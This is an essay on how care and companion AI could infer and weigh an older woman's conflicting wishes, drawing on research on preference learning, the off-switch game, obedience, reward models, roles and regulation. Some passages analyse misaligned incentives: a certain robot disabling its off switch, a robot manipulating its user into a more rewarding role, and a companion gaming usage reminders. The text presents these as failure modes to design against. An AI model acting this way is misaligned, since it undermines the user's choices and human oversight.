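The proof that the absurd explanations are among the simplest holds for any programming language in which a few basic operations are short to write. The claim that realistic explanations are longer is a plausible conjecture but has not been proved. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people's judgements of what is rational vary between cultures and even with the order in which questions are asked, which suggests that no short formula produces them.

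Ruth telling the robot that she wants to sleep doesn't avoid the problem, because speech is also behaviour that the robot has to interpret. To treat her statement as evidence of her desires, the robot has to assume that she is usually sincere and usually knows what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and argue that people must share many of them, since we often agree about what others want and when they are being irrational. A designer has to build these assumptions into the system because it can't learn them from observation alone.

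### What psychology can add

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built a system with some of these assumptions. It models a person walking around a small grid of streets looking for somewhere to eat. The walker may discount hyperbolically, and the system distinguishes two ways of handling temptation. A "naive" walker sets off for the vegetarian café but goes into a doughnut shop on the way. A "sophisticated" walker foresees this and takes a longer route that avoids the shop. From the walker's path, the system calculates the probability of each of many combinations of tastes, beliefs, impatience and random error.

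In one test, the walker made three trips, eating doughnuts on the first and last and going to the café on the second. A system that ignored temptation would infer that she preferred doughnuts. The system that allowed for temptation gave a 59% probability that she preferred the café, because on the second trip she had gone out of her way to avoid the doughnut shop. When 50 people saw the same three trips, 54% of them also thought she preferred the café. The margin of error was seven points, so this doesn't establish that most people would agree, but it does show that many people don't judge preferences only by counting choices.

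Ruth might do something similar. If she unplugs the speaker she uses to talk to her companion and leaves it in the kitchen before bed, that is evidence for the second explanation, since someone who simply preferred to talk would have little reason to unplug it. The inference still relies on the normative assumption that people don't usually go to trouble to keep themselves from what they want most, but few would reject it.

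Other assumptions are riskier. Evans and colleagues judged their system by whether it agreed with ordinary people, and they say that finding a better standard is a priority for further work. If the people who set the standard think that a woman of 82 ought to be in bed by eleven, the system may learn to treat a harmless pleasure as weakness of will. People's explanations also depended on what they knew about the walker. Those who had seen her choose the café on earlier trips rated temptation as the best explanation for a detour or a doughnut. Those who knew nothing about her more often suggested that she had different preferences or didn't know which shops were open.

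Ruth may also still be finding out what late nights do to her. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study how to infer the goals of someone who makes poor choices at first and improves with practice. They consider people whose average loss from poor choices shrinks towards zero, and people whose behaviour settles into noisy rationality. They prove guarantees for some methods of inference and show that no guarantee is possible for others. Their results offer some hope if Ruth's late nights are a beginner's mistake, but don't apply if she has been giving in to the same temptation for years, because they assume a person who improves.

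### Letting the person decide

A robot that can't be sure which explanation is right could leave the decision to Ruth. Researchers study this possibility with assistance games, which *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines formally. In these games, a person and a robot act in the same world and receive the same payoff, but only the person knows the reward function. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) lists the principles behind the approach: the robot's only aim is to satisfy human preferences, it starts out uncertain what they are, and it learns about them from human behaviour.

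Because both players gain when the robot learns, the person has a reason to teach it. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) reports that in the solutions to larger games, the person acts in ways that reveal her goals and the robot interprets those actions as lessons. For example, Ruth might make a point of going to bed early in the robot's first week.

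Uncertainty also gives the robot a reason to accept being switched off. In *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), a robot chooses between acting at once, switching itself off, and announcing its plan so that the person can stop it. Suppose Ruth's carer robot is considering whether to turn off the speaker at eleven. It estimates a 60% chance that this would be worth 6 to her and a 40% chance that it would be worth −4. If she switches the robot off, the conversation continues and the value is 0.

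| What the robot does | Calculation | Expected value for Ruth |
|---|---|---|
| Turns off the speaker without asking | (0.6 × 6) − (0.4 × 4) | 2.0 |
| Switches itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Announces its plan, and Ruth always judges correctly | (0.6 × 6) + (0.4 × 0) | 3.6 |
| Announces its plan, but Ruth stops it half the time when it would have helped her | 0.6 × 0.5 × 6 | 1.8 |

If Ruth judges correctly, the robot does best by letting her decide. She will switch it off only when its plan would have harmed her, so being switched off serves the robot's own aim. The advantage of letting her decide grows as the robot becomes less certain of what she wants, and disappears if it is certain. A robot that is certain, but thinks she might make a mistake, has a reason to disable the switch.

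In the last row, Ruth gives in to temptation. Asking her is now worth less than acting, so the robot turns off the speaker without consulting her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch, but that this reasoning would clearly not apply to an adult with a physical disability. Ruth's case lies somewhere in between, because she is competent but may be bad at stopping.

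Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a robot that served an irrational person's preferences as well as possible would take control away from her. They concede that their formalism leaves out self-determination. A designer could add it by counting a loss to Ruth whenever the robot acts without asking. In this example, any loss greater than 0.2 makes asking the better choice again. But the robot can't reliably infer the size of that loss from her behaviour, so the designer or Ruth has to set it.

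All this assumes Ruth has a reward function for the robot to discover. If the third explanation is right and she has no settled ranking, she may have nothing definite to reveal. Benavoli and colleagues extend the off-switch problem to people who can't compare some options, perhaps because they have several utility functions in mind. In one of their models of choice, a person who can't tell two options apart may select both rather than pick one at random. A robot that accepted "both" or "I don't know" could learn that Ruth was undecided. If it forced her to choose, it might mistake her guess for a preference.

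*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats a shutdown command as part of the same kind of game. It requires that the robot neither block the command nor try to cause it, and that it otherwise keep doing its job. The ban on causing the command matters too, because a robot that provoked Ruth into switching it off every night would also be useless.

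### When her orders conflict

At nine, Ruth tells the robot to stop her at eleven, but when eleven comes she tells it to let her carry on. A robot that simply obeys will follow her latest order, so the earlier one has no effect.

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares a robot that always obeys with one that treats orders as evidence of what the person wants. If the person sometimes gives poor orders and the second robot has the right model of her, it does better on average, but only by sometimes disobeying. Its long-run advantage is greatest with people whose orders are least reliable, although it takes longer to learn what they want.

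Suppose that over 20 evenings Ruth says "stop me" every time at nine, and at eleven says "carry on" 16 times and "stop" four times. A robot that assumes she has one fixed preference, which she expresses with random errors, will count 24 orders to stop and 16 to carry on. It will infer that she prefers to stop and turn off the speaker every night from then on. If it had listened only at eleven, it would have heard "carry on" four times out of five and let her talk every night. The robot's conclusion depends on when it listens because its model cannot represent a person who reliably wants different things at different times.

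Milli and colleagues also tested what happens when the robot's model is wrong. In their simulations, each action had ten features that might matter to the person. Robots whose models contained extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than they should have but still did well. Robots whose models lacked relevant features disobeyed too much, and sometimes did worse than robots that obeyed every order. The model in Ruth's robot might include her sleep and the length of her conversations but not anniversaries. On the anniversary of her sister's death, the robot would cut off a conversation she had good reason to continue.

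As a safeguard, Milli and colleagues have the robot obey a first batch of orders, ten in their simulations, while it checks whether its model can explain each one on its own. If too many seem senseless under the model, the model is probably missing something, and the robot keeps obeying. The team concludes that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but should err on the side of obedience for now. That seems right for Ruth's bedtime, where wrongly refusing her would take away her choice, while wrongly obeying her would mean she lost some sleep. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues, 2026) argues that people should sometimes reject a machine's refusal, because the machine can be wrong too.

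### Moods that the ratings leave out

Most chatbots learn from ratings rather than from watching people's lives, but ratings have a similar weakness. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) study what they call hidden context, which is anything that affects a person's rating but is missing from the reward model's input. It can be who the rater is, the standard she was applying or the day of the week. A passing mood also counts, unless she reveals it in the conversation.

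Suppose Ruth is cheerful on 80% of evenings and low on the rest, and her companion can either joke with her or ask gently how she is.

| Reply | Value when she is cheerful | Value when she is low | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joke | 6 | 0 | 4.8 |
| Gentle question | 5 | 10 | 6.0 |

The gentle question is better on average because Ruth prefers the joke only slightly on good evenings but badly needs the question on low ones. If she compares the two replies each evening, however, she will pick the joke 80% of the time, and the reward model will give it the higher score, because her choices don't record how much the difference matters to her.

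Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that standard training on comparisons ranks replies by a Borda count, which here is the average probability that a reply beats the others. A reply that often wins by a little can therefore outrank one that rarely wins but does so by a lot. They also prove that no method can always recover average values from comparisons alone, however many it collects. The standard method does rank replies correctly when the hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every reply. Ruth's low moods don't meet that condition, because they affect the two replies very differently.

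A known weakness of the Borda count is that voters can gain by misreporting their preferences. This could happen even when one person gives all the ratings. At nine, Ruth might exaggerate how much she dislikes long conversations to outweigh the ratings she expects to give at eleven.

The team proposes having the reward model learn a range of possible scores for each reply instead of a single number. A developer can take a wide range as a sign that something unseen is affecting the ratings. The companion could also be cautious and choose the reply whose range has the highest low end. In Ruth's case, the low end is 0 for the joke and 5 for the gentle question, so it would ask the question. The reward model would need comparisons with many other replies to learn these ranges, because an 80/20 split between two replies could have many causes.

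Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the method on ratings that mixed two standards, with some raters choosing the more helpful reply and others the less harmful one. The replies explained 53% of the variation in scores, compared with 89% and 77% when the team trained on each standard separately, so the method detected the mixture without being given any information about it. The team then used prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher 25% of the time, while a cautious version of the new model did so 13% of the time, with only a small loss in its ability to recognise helpful replies.

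The experiment did not ask people to rate a companion while in different moods, so whether the method would work for one is a guess. Caution could also make a companion dull, because it would always choose a safe question over a joke that might fall flat. If the range of ratings for a reply is wide, the companion may do better to find out what kind of evening Ruth is having.

### How these methods compare with human care

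Christian describes the development of these methods as a series of changes in how people relate to machines. With a handwritten reward, the person is like a manager setting incentives for a subordinate. With inverse reinforcement learning, the person is more like a teacher with an apprentice. Learning from ratings produces whatever a focus group would approve of most, which for Ruth means relying on the judgement of people who have never met her.

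He considers the apprentice closest to a carer, because it takes on another person's goals as its own. Children do this from about 18 months, when they will open a door for an adult whose hands are full. But an apprentice learns from demonstrations, and someone who needs care often can't demonstrate what she needs help with. Carers also give help that nobody has asked for, and sometimes refuse requests. A system that inferred a compulsive gambler's wants from his behaviour would help him gamble.

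Christian suggests four grounds on which a carer might refuse, each of which could apply to Ruth at eleven o'clock:

- The carer or other people have wants of their own. The neighbours may be able to hear the conversation through the wall.
- Her future self may be grateful. She might be glad of the sleep tomorrow.
- Some of her goals may be higher than others. She may care more about lunch with her friend than about another hour of talk.
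- Some things may be good for her whether she wants them or not, and sleep is probably one of them.

The robot can't derive any of these grounds from Ruth's behaviour without assumptions about whose wants count and which matter most. Christian also takes most of his examples from parenting, and a parent may stop a child from touching an electrical socket without asking what the child wants. Ruth is a competent adult, so the last three grounds are better reasons for advising her to go to bed than for turning off the speaker. The first can justify more than advice, since adults owe their neighbours some quiet.

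The largest gap Christian finds is the failure to account for how good care helps people look after each other and, where possible, need less care. He accepts that care in old age can't aim at independence as raising a child does, but thinks it should keep something of that spirit. If Ruth began ringing her friends in the evening instead of talking to her companion, a good carer would be pleased. But a companion that had inferred from her late nights that she most wanted to talk to it would have a reason to win her back.

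## How do designers, developers and lawmakers handle the conflicts?

Ruth's robot can't infer from her behaviour alone which of her conflicting desires should take priority, so someone has to give it a rule. Designers have tried basing such rules on scored duties, social roles and agreements with the user. Developers also choose training objectives and write principles for their models. Lawmakers set limits that apply whatever objective a developer chooses.

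### Scoring a robot's duties

Suppose a robot reminds a patient to take a tablet and he refuses. Telling a doctor or nurse might protect his health, but it would go against his decision. Anderson and Anderson's *GENETH* describes a program that learns from ethicists how to settle this conflict. The program relies on prima facie duties, which are obligations that hold unless a more important one overrides them.

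An ethicist gives the program cases and says whether the robot should notify someone in each. The program scores each action by how far it fulfils or violates each duty, then subtracts the scores for keeping quiet from those for notifying. It starts with a rule that treats both actions as equally good and tightens the rule until it fits every case.

The ethicist first enters a case in which missing the dose would harm the patient, and says that the robot should notify. The program infers a duty to prevent harm from this. In the next case, the dose would only make the patient a little more comfortable, and the ethicist says that the robot should not notify. The program can't derive this answer, because notifying scores better on the only duty involved, benefit to the patient. It prompts the ethicist for the missing duty, and the ethicist adds respect for autonomy.

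The ethicist then enters a case in which the tablet would eliminate debilitating symptoms, and says that the robot should notify. On the existing scale, this case looks identical to the previous one, so the program reports a contradiction. The ethicist resolves it by widening the scale for benefit from ±1 to ±2. In the last case, the patient doesn't respond at all, which leads to another contradiction and a new duty to maintain interaction. The table shows how much better or worse notifying is than keeping quiet.

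| Case | Preventing harm | Benefit | Autonomy | Interaction | Ethicist's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing the dose would do harm | +2 | 0 | −2 | 0 | Notify |
| The tablet has a small benefit | 0 | +2 | −2 | 0 | Do not notify |
| The tablet has a considerable benefit | 0 | +4 | −2 | 0 | Notify |
| The tablet has a small benefit, and the patient does not respond | 0 | +2 | −2 | +2 | Notify |

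Under the final rule, the robot notifies someone if doing so is at least 1 point better for preventing harm, 1 point better for interaction or 3 points better for benefit. It also notifies someone if doing so reduces autonomy little or not at all and is not much worse in other ways.

The Andersons put an earlier version of the rule, without the duty to maintain interaction, into Nao, a small humanoid robot. In their Scientific American article *Robot Be Good*, they write that a doctor tells the robot when the medicine is due, how much harm missing it could cause, how much good taking it could do, and how long each effect would take. The robot recalculates its scores as time passes. It reminds the patient once reminding is better than not reminding, and notifies the doctor only when the patient could come to harm or lose considerable benefit.

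In *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents*, Anderson and Anderson imagine how a more capable robot would use such a rule in a care home. The robot reminds a resident to take a medicine that will make him more comfortable. The resident, who is in the middle of a conversation, says he will take it later, and the robot accepts this. By the time it returns, he will soon be in a lot of pain without the medicine, but he ignores the robot. It explains why it can't accept another delay, and when he still doesn't answer, it tells a nurse.

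This approach works well for a competent adult whose choice affects mainly himself, and the robot can explain its decision by citing the cases behind the rule. But the rule doesn't distinguish mild harm from serious harm, so once the ethicist has classed a missed dose as harmful, the patient's autonomy can never outweigh even a mild harm. Sorell and Draper, who normally put autonomy before safety, would interfere only to prevent something grave. The Andersons' rule is easier to defend because the robot only tells someone and never forces the patient to take anything.

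Hooker and Kim (2018), in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, object that the rule can be no better than the intuitions of the ethicists who trained it. People's moral intuitions shift with irrelevant details, and Hooker and Kim doubt that experts' intuitions are more reliable. Their evidence on experts is indirect, because it concerns whether ethicists live up to their own beliefs. The Andersons reply that ethicists agree about many ordinary cases, and that a machine should not decide alone where they disagree. But a robot whose patient has refused his tablet has to decide, because saying nothing is one of its two options.

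Hooker and Kim also argue that a score is the wrong way to represent autonomy. They imagine a company that has an innocent manager jailed to please its shareholders. If 10,000 shareholders each gain one point, the manager's autonomy must be worth more than 10,000 points to protect her, but if only one shareholder gains, 2 points are enough. The medication rule avoids this problem because it considers one patient and caps every score. A designer who extended the rule to Ruth, her daughter and her neighbours would face it.

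Their alternative starts from a person's reasons. If a woman plans to cross the road when no cars are coming, someone who pulls her out of the path of a car she hasn't noticed is not interfering with her plan. Similarly, if Ruth plans to go to the shop provided she is steady on her feet, a robot that stops her at the door to mention her new tablets is helping her carry out her plan. The same approach rules out convenient lies, such as telling Ruth that the doctor is on his way so that she takes her medicine. If every carer robot lied whenever it was convenient, nobody would believe them and the lies would stop working.

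However, Hooker and Kim hold that interfering with behaviour that has no coherent rationale does not violate autonomy, though it may be wrong for other reasons. On this view, autonomy would not protect a man with dementia who wants to go into the garden but can't explain why, and he may need that protection more than Ruth does.

### Nurse, friend or servant

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that a person's preferences are the wrong target for a general-purpose assistant because they derive from her values and reasons, can be incomplete, and may in some cases be morally unacceptable. It suggests that the assistant should instead meet the standards of its role. *Positive Alignment* (2026) builds on this argument and adds that preferences still provide useful information. It also quotes the view that training on human ratings already teaches role standards, because raters apply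 criteria for a good assistant rather than express their own desires.

A role can settle a conflict that Ruth's preferences don't resolve. Here is how a good servant, friend and nurse might each respond to her.

| Situation | Servant | Friend | Nurse |
|---|---|---|---|
| She asks for a whisky after taking a sleeping tablet. | Pours it | Asks what sort of day she has had, and mentions the tablet | Explains the danger and does not pour it |
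| She asks whether she was right to send back her daughter's present. | Offers to post a note if she wants to write one | Tells her it was unkind | Listens, and leaves the quarrel to her |
| She wants to keep talking at eleven. | Stays as long as she likes | Stays, but mentions tomorrow's lunch | Tells her what too little sleep is doing to her, then lets her choose |

But one machine may have all three roles. Manzini, Keeling and colleagues point out in *The Code That Binds Us* that people use general assistants in open-ended ways that blur the roles. A young person learning to code from an AI tutor, for example, may start confiding in it. If Ruth asks her nurse robot to pour the whisky "as a friend", the standards of nursing and friendship lead to different answers, and neither set of standards determines which role applies.

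Letting the robot influence its own role would create another problem. Suppose a designer gives it a separate reward function for each role, and it tries to get as much total reward as it can. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* shows that such a system has an incentive to get into the contexts that give the most reward. If the robot scores 9 points a day as a servant, because fetching things is easy, and 5 points a day as a nurse, it would score more by persuading Ruth that she doesn't need a nurse.

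The paper's solution is to make the robot's preferences incomplete, so that it compares two possible months only if they contain the same roles at the same times. The robot would then try to do well in whichever role it has, nurse or servant, but would not prefer one to the other. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, nobody yet knows how to build this at scale. The robot would also have no reason of its own to become a nurse when Ruth falls, so a person would have to write the rule for changing roles.

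The standards of a role also change. Doctors used to make decisions for their patients, but patients in many countries now expect to share in them. A robot trained on the older standard would be a good nurse by the standards of 1950. *Positive Alignment* proposes that developers justify the standards they choose through fair discussion with the people affected. That could settle what nurses in general should do, though Ruth may still want a nurse who is stricter or more easygoing than most.

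### Agreements that bind a later self

Ruth could settle some conflicts herself in advance, as when she asks her robot at nine to end the conversation at eleven. Odysseus does something similar in the *Odyssey*. He wants to hear the Sirens without steering towards them, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore him if he begs for release.

Under Hooker and Kim's theory, this can respect Ruth's autonomy. If she has given informed consent to being stopped at eleven, her plan for the evening is to talk only until eleven, and a robot that stops her then does not interfere with that plan. But at eleven she may make a new plan without that limit. The robot then has to decide whether she can withdraw her consent, and the theory supports stopping her only if she can't.

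The usual tests of valid consent don't distinguish between the two Ruths. Manzini and colleagues list three from medical ethics: the person must have the capacity to consent, must not be under someone else's control, and must know the relevant facts. Ruth passes all three at nine and probably at eleven too. Odysseus is different because the song takes away his judgement, as he knew it would. An agreement has the most authority when the person who made it later can't think clearly, in a way they foresaw, and much less when they have simply changed their mind.

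For Ruth's bedtime, a designer could make the agreement slightly inconvenient to break. The robot might say goodnight at eleven and resume the conversation only if she asks again ten minutes later. If she had been talking out of habit, she would probably be in bed by then, but on the anniversary of her sister's death she could wait and keep talking. She could cancel the agreement any morning, when she isn't tempted to stay up, and it could lapse after a month unless she renewed it.

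A delay doesn't help when the later self can no longer understand the agreement. Suppose Ruth finds talking dolls humiliating and signs a statement that nobody may ever give her one. Five years later, she has dementia, sees another resident's Hyodol and wants to hold it. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued in *Life's Dominion* (1993) that the wishes people formed while competent should govern their care, even if they now seem content with something else. The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser objected that this sacrifices the present person to one who no longer exists in the same way.

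Dresser's view seems better in this case, because taking the doll away would deprive Ruth of a real pleasure for the sake of an opinion she no longer remembers. Dworkin's view is stronger where breaking the agreement would harm something she had spent her life protecting. If she had asked that her children never hear recordings of her private conversations, her failure to object now would be a poor reason to play them.

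### Companions with deliberate limits

Ruth can only make such agreements if she sees the need for them. Shi proposes that designers build some limits into the companion from the start, an approach called bounded alignment. The companion would give real support but leave room for human relationships. It might be unavailable at certain hours, so that the user has to look for company elsewhere. It would regularly remind the user of what it can't do, instead of imitating human care as closely as possible. It would also let the user control the pace and boundaries of a conversation, even if that meant she used it less.

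These limits address the conflict between comfort now and a good social life later. Shi would judge the result by how satisfied a person is and by what happens to her human relationships, including how well she still tolerates their emotional demands. That is a better test than engagement, because a companion would score badly if Ruth stopped seeing her friends.

But many older people turn to a companion at night because nobody else is available, and closing it then would only leave them alone. Users also want control over a conversation when they are vulnerable, and being cut off by a machine can feel like a betrayal. Shi wants the user to have that control, which conflicts with the rest of the proposal, because a user who sets the boundaries can keep the companion open all night, and letting the designer set them takes the control away from her.

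Better timing would remove part of the problem. A companion meant to encourage human contact could close on weekday afternoons, when Ruth's friends are awake and the community centre is open, and stay available at three in the morning. Shi reports that people find safety measures disruptive when they arrive before someone has finished expressing a feeling, so the companion should also not close in the middle of a painful conversation. For someone with no friends to visit, a provider would need to arrange human company before limiting access to the companion, which would cost far more than changing a timer.

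Limits are also harder to accept once people have become attached. Manzini and colleagues report that when Replika's maker discontinued some features of its companions, users went to social media in distress. Some felt they had lost their best friend, and one said a partner had "got a lobotomy". Fixing a companion's hours from the first day would probably cause less grief than suddenly imposing them later, though nobody seems to have compared the two.

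### Training for long-term well-being

Limits on a companion's behaviour don't change what its training rewards. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, want developers to change those rewards. They argue that every provider of large language models should offer at least one widely available mode trained and tested for users' long-term well-being. Users would opt in, and the ordinary mode could stay as it is for tasks such as coding and summarising.

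In this mode, the user would choose a role for the model. A concierge does what she asks, a collaborator thinks the problem through with her, and a coach challenges her. When the model disagrees, it would briefly explain why, citing her goals or the evidence, and she could overrule it. It would also watch for patterns across conversations, such as lost sleep or repeated requests for reassurance. It might then slow down, describe the pattern and ask whether she wants a different mode, before suggesting outside help.

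The hard part is finding something to train on, because the good or harm may appear weeks after a reply. Anderson and colleagues give the example of someone who keeps asking for reassurance about a romantic interest. "They're probably just busy" may be a fine answer once. Repeated for weeks, it can stop the user from facing the truth, and no rating of a single reply will record this. They suggest three sources of better signals:

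- Cheap signals score a single reply for features that psychologists associate with well-being, such as helping the user to see another person's point of view. Researchers would still have to check that these features lead to better lives.
- A more expensive method trains a second model to predict, partway through a conversation, how things will turn out for the user.
- The most expensive method compares whole conversations by their results, for example by whether people later regretted what they did.

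Predictions can help by spreading a distant reward over many replies. Suppose the second model predicts that Ruth will rate her month at 5 out of 10. After a comforting reply it predicts 7, after a later conversation it predicts 6, and at the end of the month she gives it 6. If the reward at each step is the change in the forecast, the companion receives +2, −1 and 0, a total of 1. These rewards always add up to the final rating minus the first forecast, so the companion gains nothing overall from a reply that raises the forecast for only a few days. As Anderson and colleagues point out, someone still has to decide what the distant reward should measure.

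Reduced regret, one of their proposed measures, fits Ruth's late nights well, since she wishes the next morning that she had stopped. But a measure taken only at the end would also reward a companion for changing what she wanted. Asking her beforehand what she hopes for, and checking later whether it happened, would give some protection against this.

Anderson and colleagues expect critics to call the mode paternalistic. They answer that users choose it, see the reasons for any disagreement and can leave at any time, though they concede that default settings and labels can still steer people. This answer is convincing for someone who wants a coach, but the mode can't do much for Ruth at eleven o'clock if she can switch the coach to a concierge with one tap. People who most need to hear an unwelcome opinion may be the least likely to choose the mode. Follow-up questions about a person's life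 also produce sensitive data, so Anderson and colleagues propose asking as few as possible.

### Who decides what well-being is?

Two questionnaires that Anderson and colleagues recommend could score the same life differently. The Satisfaction with Life Scale measures overall satisfaction, while the PERMA Profiler has separate scores for positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment. If Ruth became happily solitary and spent her days in the garden, she might score well on the first but poorly on the relationships part of the second. A companion trained on the PERMA Profiler would then keep suggesting that she ring someone, whereas one trained on the Satisfaction with Life Scale would leave her in peace.

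The people around her would disagree too. Shi notes that users may value a companion for comfort and freedom from judgement, while families worry about dependence and designers need results they can measure. *Positive Alignment* proposes that people decide through public discussion which abilities AI should cultivate and which conceptions of well-being should count. It also calls for communities with different ideas of a good life to have real authorship of the models that serve them. This would stop a few companies from deciding for everyone, but a community can be just as overbearing. If Ruth's neighbours think that widows should keep busy, a model they helped to write might keep prompting her to do more.

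Manzini and colleagues only set out values that relationships between people and AI assistants should not violate, and leave each person to decide what more she wants. Benefit means that the relationship does her some good and that its burdens don't consistently outweigh that good. Flourishing concerns whether she grows, over a longer period, into the person she wants to be. Autonomy means that she acts on her own motives. Care means attending to her needs, and it applies particularly to developers because they have so much power over users who depend on them.

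This minimum rules out a companion that exploits Ruth's loneliness to sell her a subscription, however she defines well-being. It would allow both the companion that encourages her to see people and the one that leaves her in her garden. It doesn't rank the values when they conflict, as benefit and flourishing may late at night. Manzini and colleagues acknowledge that they draw on Western traditions, so people elsewhere might set the minimum differently.

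The public could reasonably set the minimum, and Ruth could choose her own goals above it. She could tell the companion that she wants to keep up with two old friends and doesn't care about making new ones. The developer could then measure whether she saw those two friends, without having to decide how sociable an 82-year-old should be.

### What developers tell their models

The largest developers address these conflicts in public documents that describe how they want their models to behave. OpenAI added a section on users' ties to other people to its Model Spec in October 2025, and Anthropic published the current style of its constitution in January 2026.

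| Subject | OpenAI's Model Spec | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Voice concerns about a request, then respect the user's decision. | Respect people's right to decide about their own lives. If a legal activity endangers only the user, generally favour her autonomy. |
| Well-being | Do not encourage self-harm, delusions or mania, and guide people in distress towards help. | Give weight to the user's long-term flourishing as well as her immediate wishes, without being paternalistic. |
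| Reliance | Support real-world relationships, and do not foster isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant. | Accept reliance that the person would endorse on reflection. Give emotional support while caring that she has other sources of it. |
| Flattery | Give honest feedback instead of praise on demand. | Avoid flattery, and be engaging only in the way that a trusted friend is. |

The two documents agree with Sorell and Draper on safety and freedom. A model that followed either document would tell Ruth about the ice and let her decide. On flattery, both put what a person needs ahead of what she might like to hear.

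OpenAI's and Anthropic's texts differ more on reliance. OpenAI's lists effects the model should avoid. Under Anthropic's, the answer depends on what each person would approve of after thinking about it, so Ruth could rely heavily on a companion if she would endorse that. This suits people with unusual lives, but the model has to guess the result of reflection that may never happen. If a year with the companion has changed Ruth's values, her approval is also weaker evidence than it would have been at the start.

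Both companies let businesses that build on their models give them a persona, within limits. A business can therefore request a devoted partner for its companion app, and the model must judge how devoted it can be without encouraging unhealthy reliance. The documents list considerations for the model to weigh, but don't give them numerical weights or set an exact limit for every case.

Written principles also have no effect unless training makes the model follow them. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2025) reports a test on difficult conversations that suggested emotional reliance. An updated version of GPT-5 behaved as the company wanted in 97% of them, compared with 50% for the previous version. But OpenAI defined the desired behaviour, chose the conversations and scored the responses automatically, so the test measures how well the model follows the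 company's idea of healthy reliance. It can't show whether users' lives went better as a result.

### Limits set by law

A law can limit a companion AI without changing what its developer rewards in training. The developer may still train it for long conversations, but the law bans some ways of getting them. China and California both limit companion AI in this way, but they differ on whom to protect.

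China's rules on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. They require services to give users a reminder after two hours of continuous use and to intervene when a user shows signs of dependence, and they forbid virtual partners for minors. California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, covers chatbots that can meet a person's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations.

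| Subject | China | California |
|---|---|---|
| Reminders during long use | After two hours | At least every three hours, for users the operator knows are minors |
| Dependence | The provider must intervene at signs of it. | No general duty to detect it |
| Minors | No virtual partners | Reasonable measures against sexually explicit images and against telling minors to engage in sexual conduct |

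SB 243 also requires operators to tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might be misled. Operators must have a published procedure for dealing with suicidal thoughts that includes referring people to crisis services. Anyone injured because an operator breaks the law can sue for damages.

If Ruth had started talking at nine, she would therefore get a reminder at eleven in China and none in California. A reminder suits her well because it interrupts her without deciding for her, but it is easy to defeat. A companion that earned a point for every minute of conversation would have an incentive to make her want to dismiss the message, or to end one conversation just before two hours and begin another. The rule would work better if the developer's objective stopped rewarding the extra time.

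The duty to intervene goes further and is harder to apply. To notice dependence, a provider has to monitor how often people talk to the companion and perhaps what they say, which reduces their privacy. It also has to tell dependence from a bad week, though no trial has established how much use is too much. A provider that fears a penalty will probably intervene too early, and a widow who talks to her companion every night after the funeral may find that it engages with her less.

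A ban ends the conflict by removing one of the options. This is easier to justify for children than for adults, because children may not be able to judge how a virtual partner will affect their expectations of real ones. A ban also affects teenagers who were using a companion to practise difficult conversations, unless a provider can offer them a version without romance.

Companies may respond to a law by withdrawing more than it requires. The South China Morning Post reported in *ByteDance and Alibaba to disable humanlike AI custom agents as new rules loom* (2026) that two of China's largest technology companies would switch off these agents as the country's new rules approached. Closing a feature is cheaper than checking every user's age and watching for dependence, but adults who used it safely also lose it.

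In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika's maker to stop processing the data of users in Italy. According to Manzini and colleagues, the authority cited the lack of age checks, as well as replies that conflicted with the safeguards owed to children and vulnerable people. An order like this can protect children from an unsuitable companion, but it can also take a companion away from isolated adults. Lawmakers could reduce the harm to those adults by requiring companies to give notice before they close a companion, let users keep their conversations, and tell them where to find human support.
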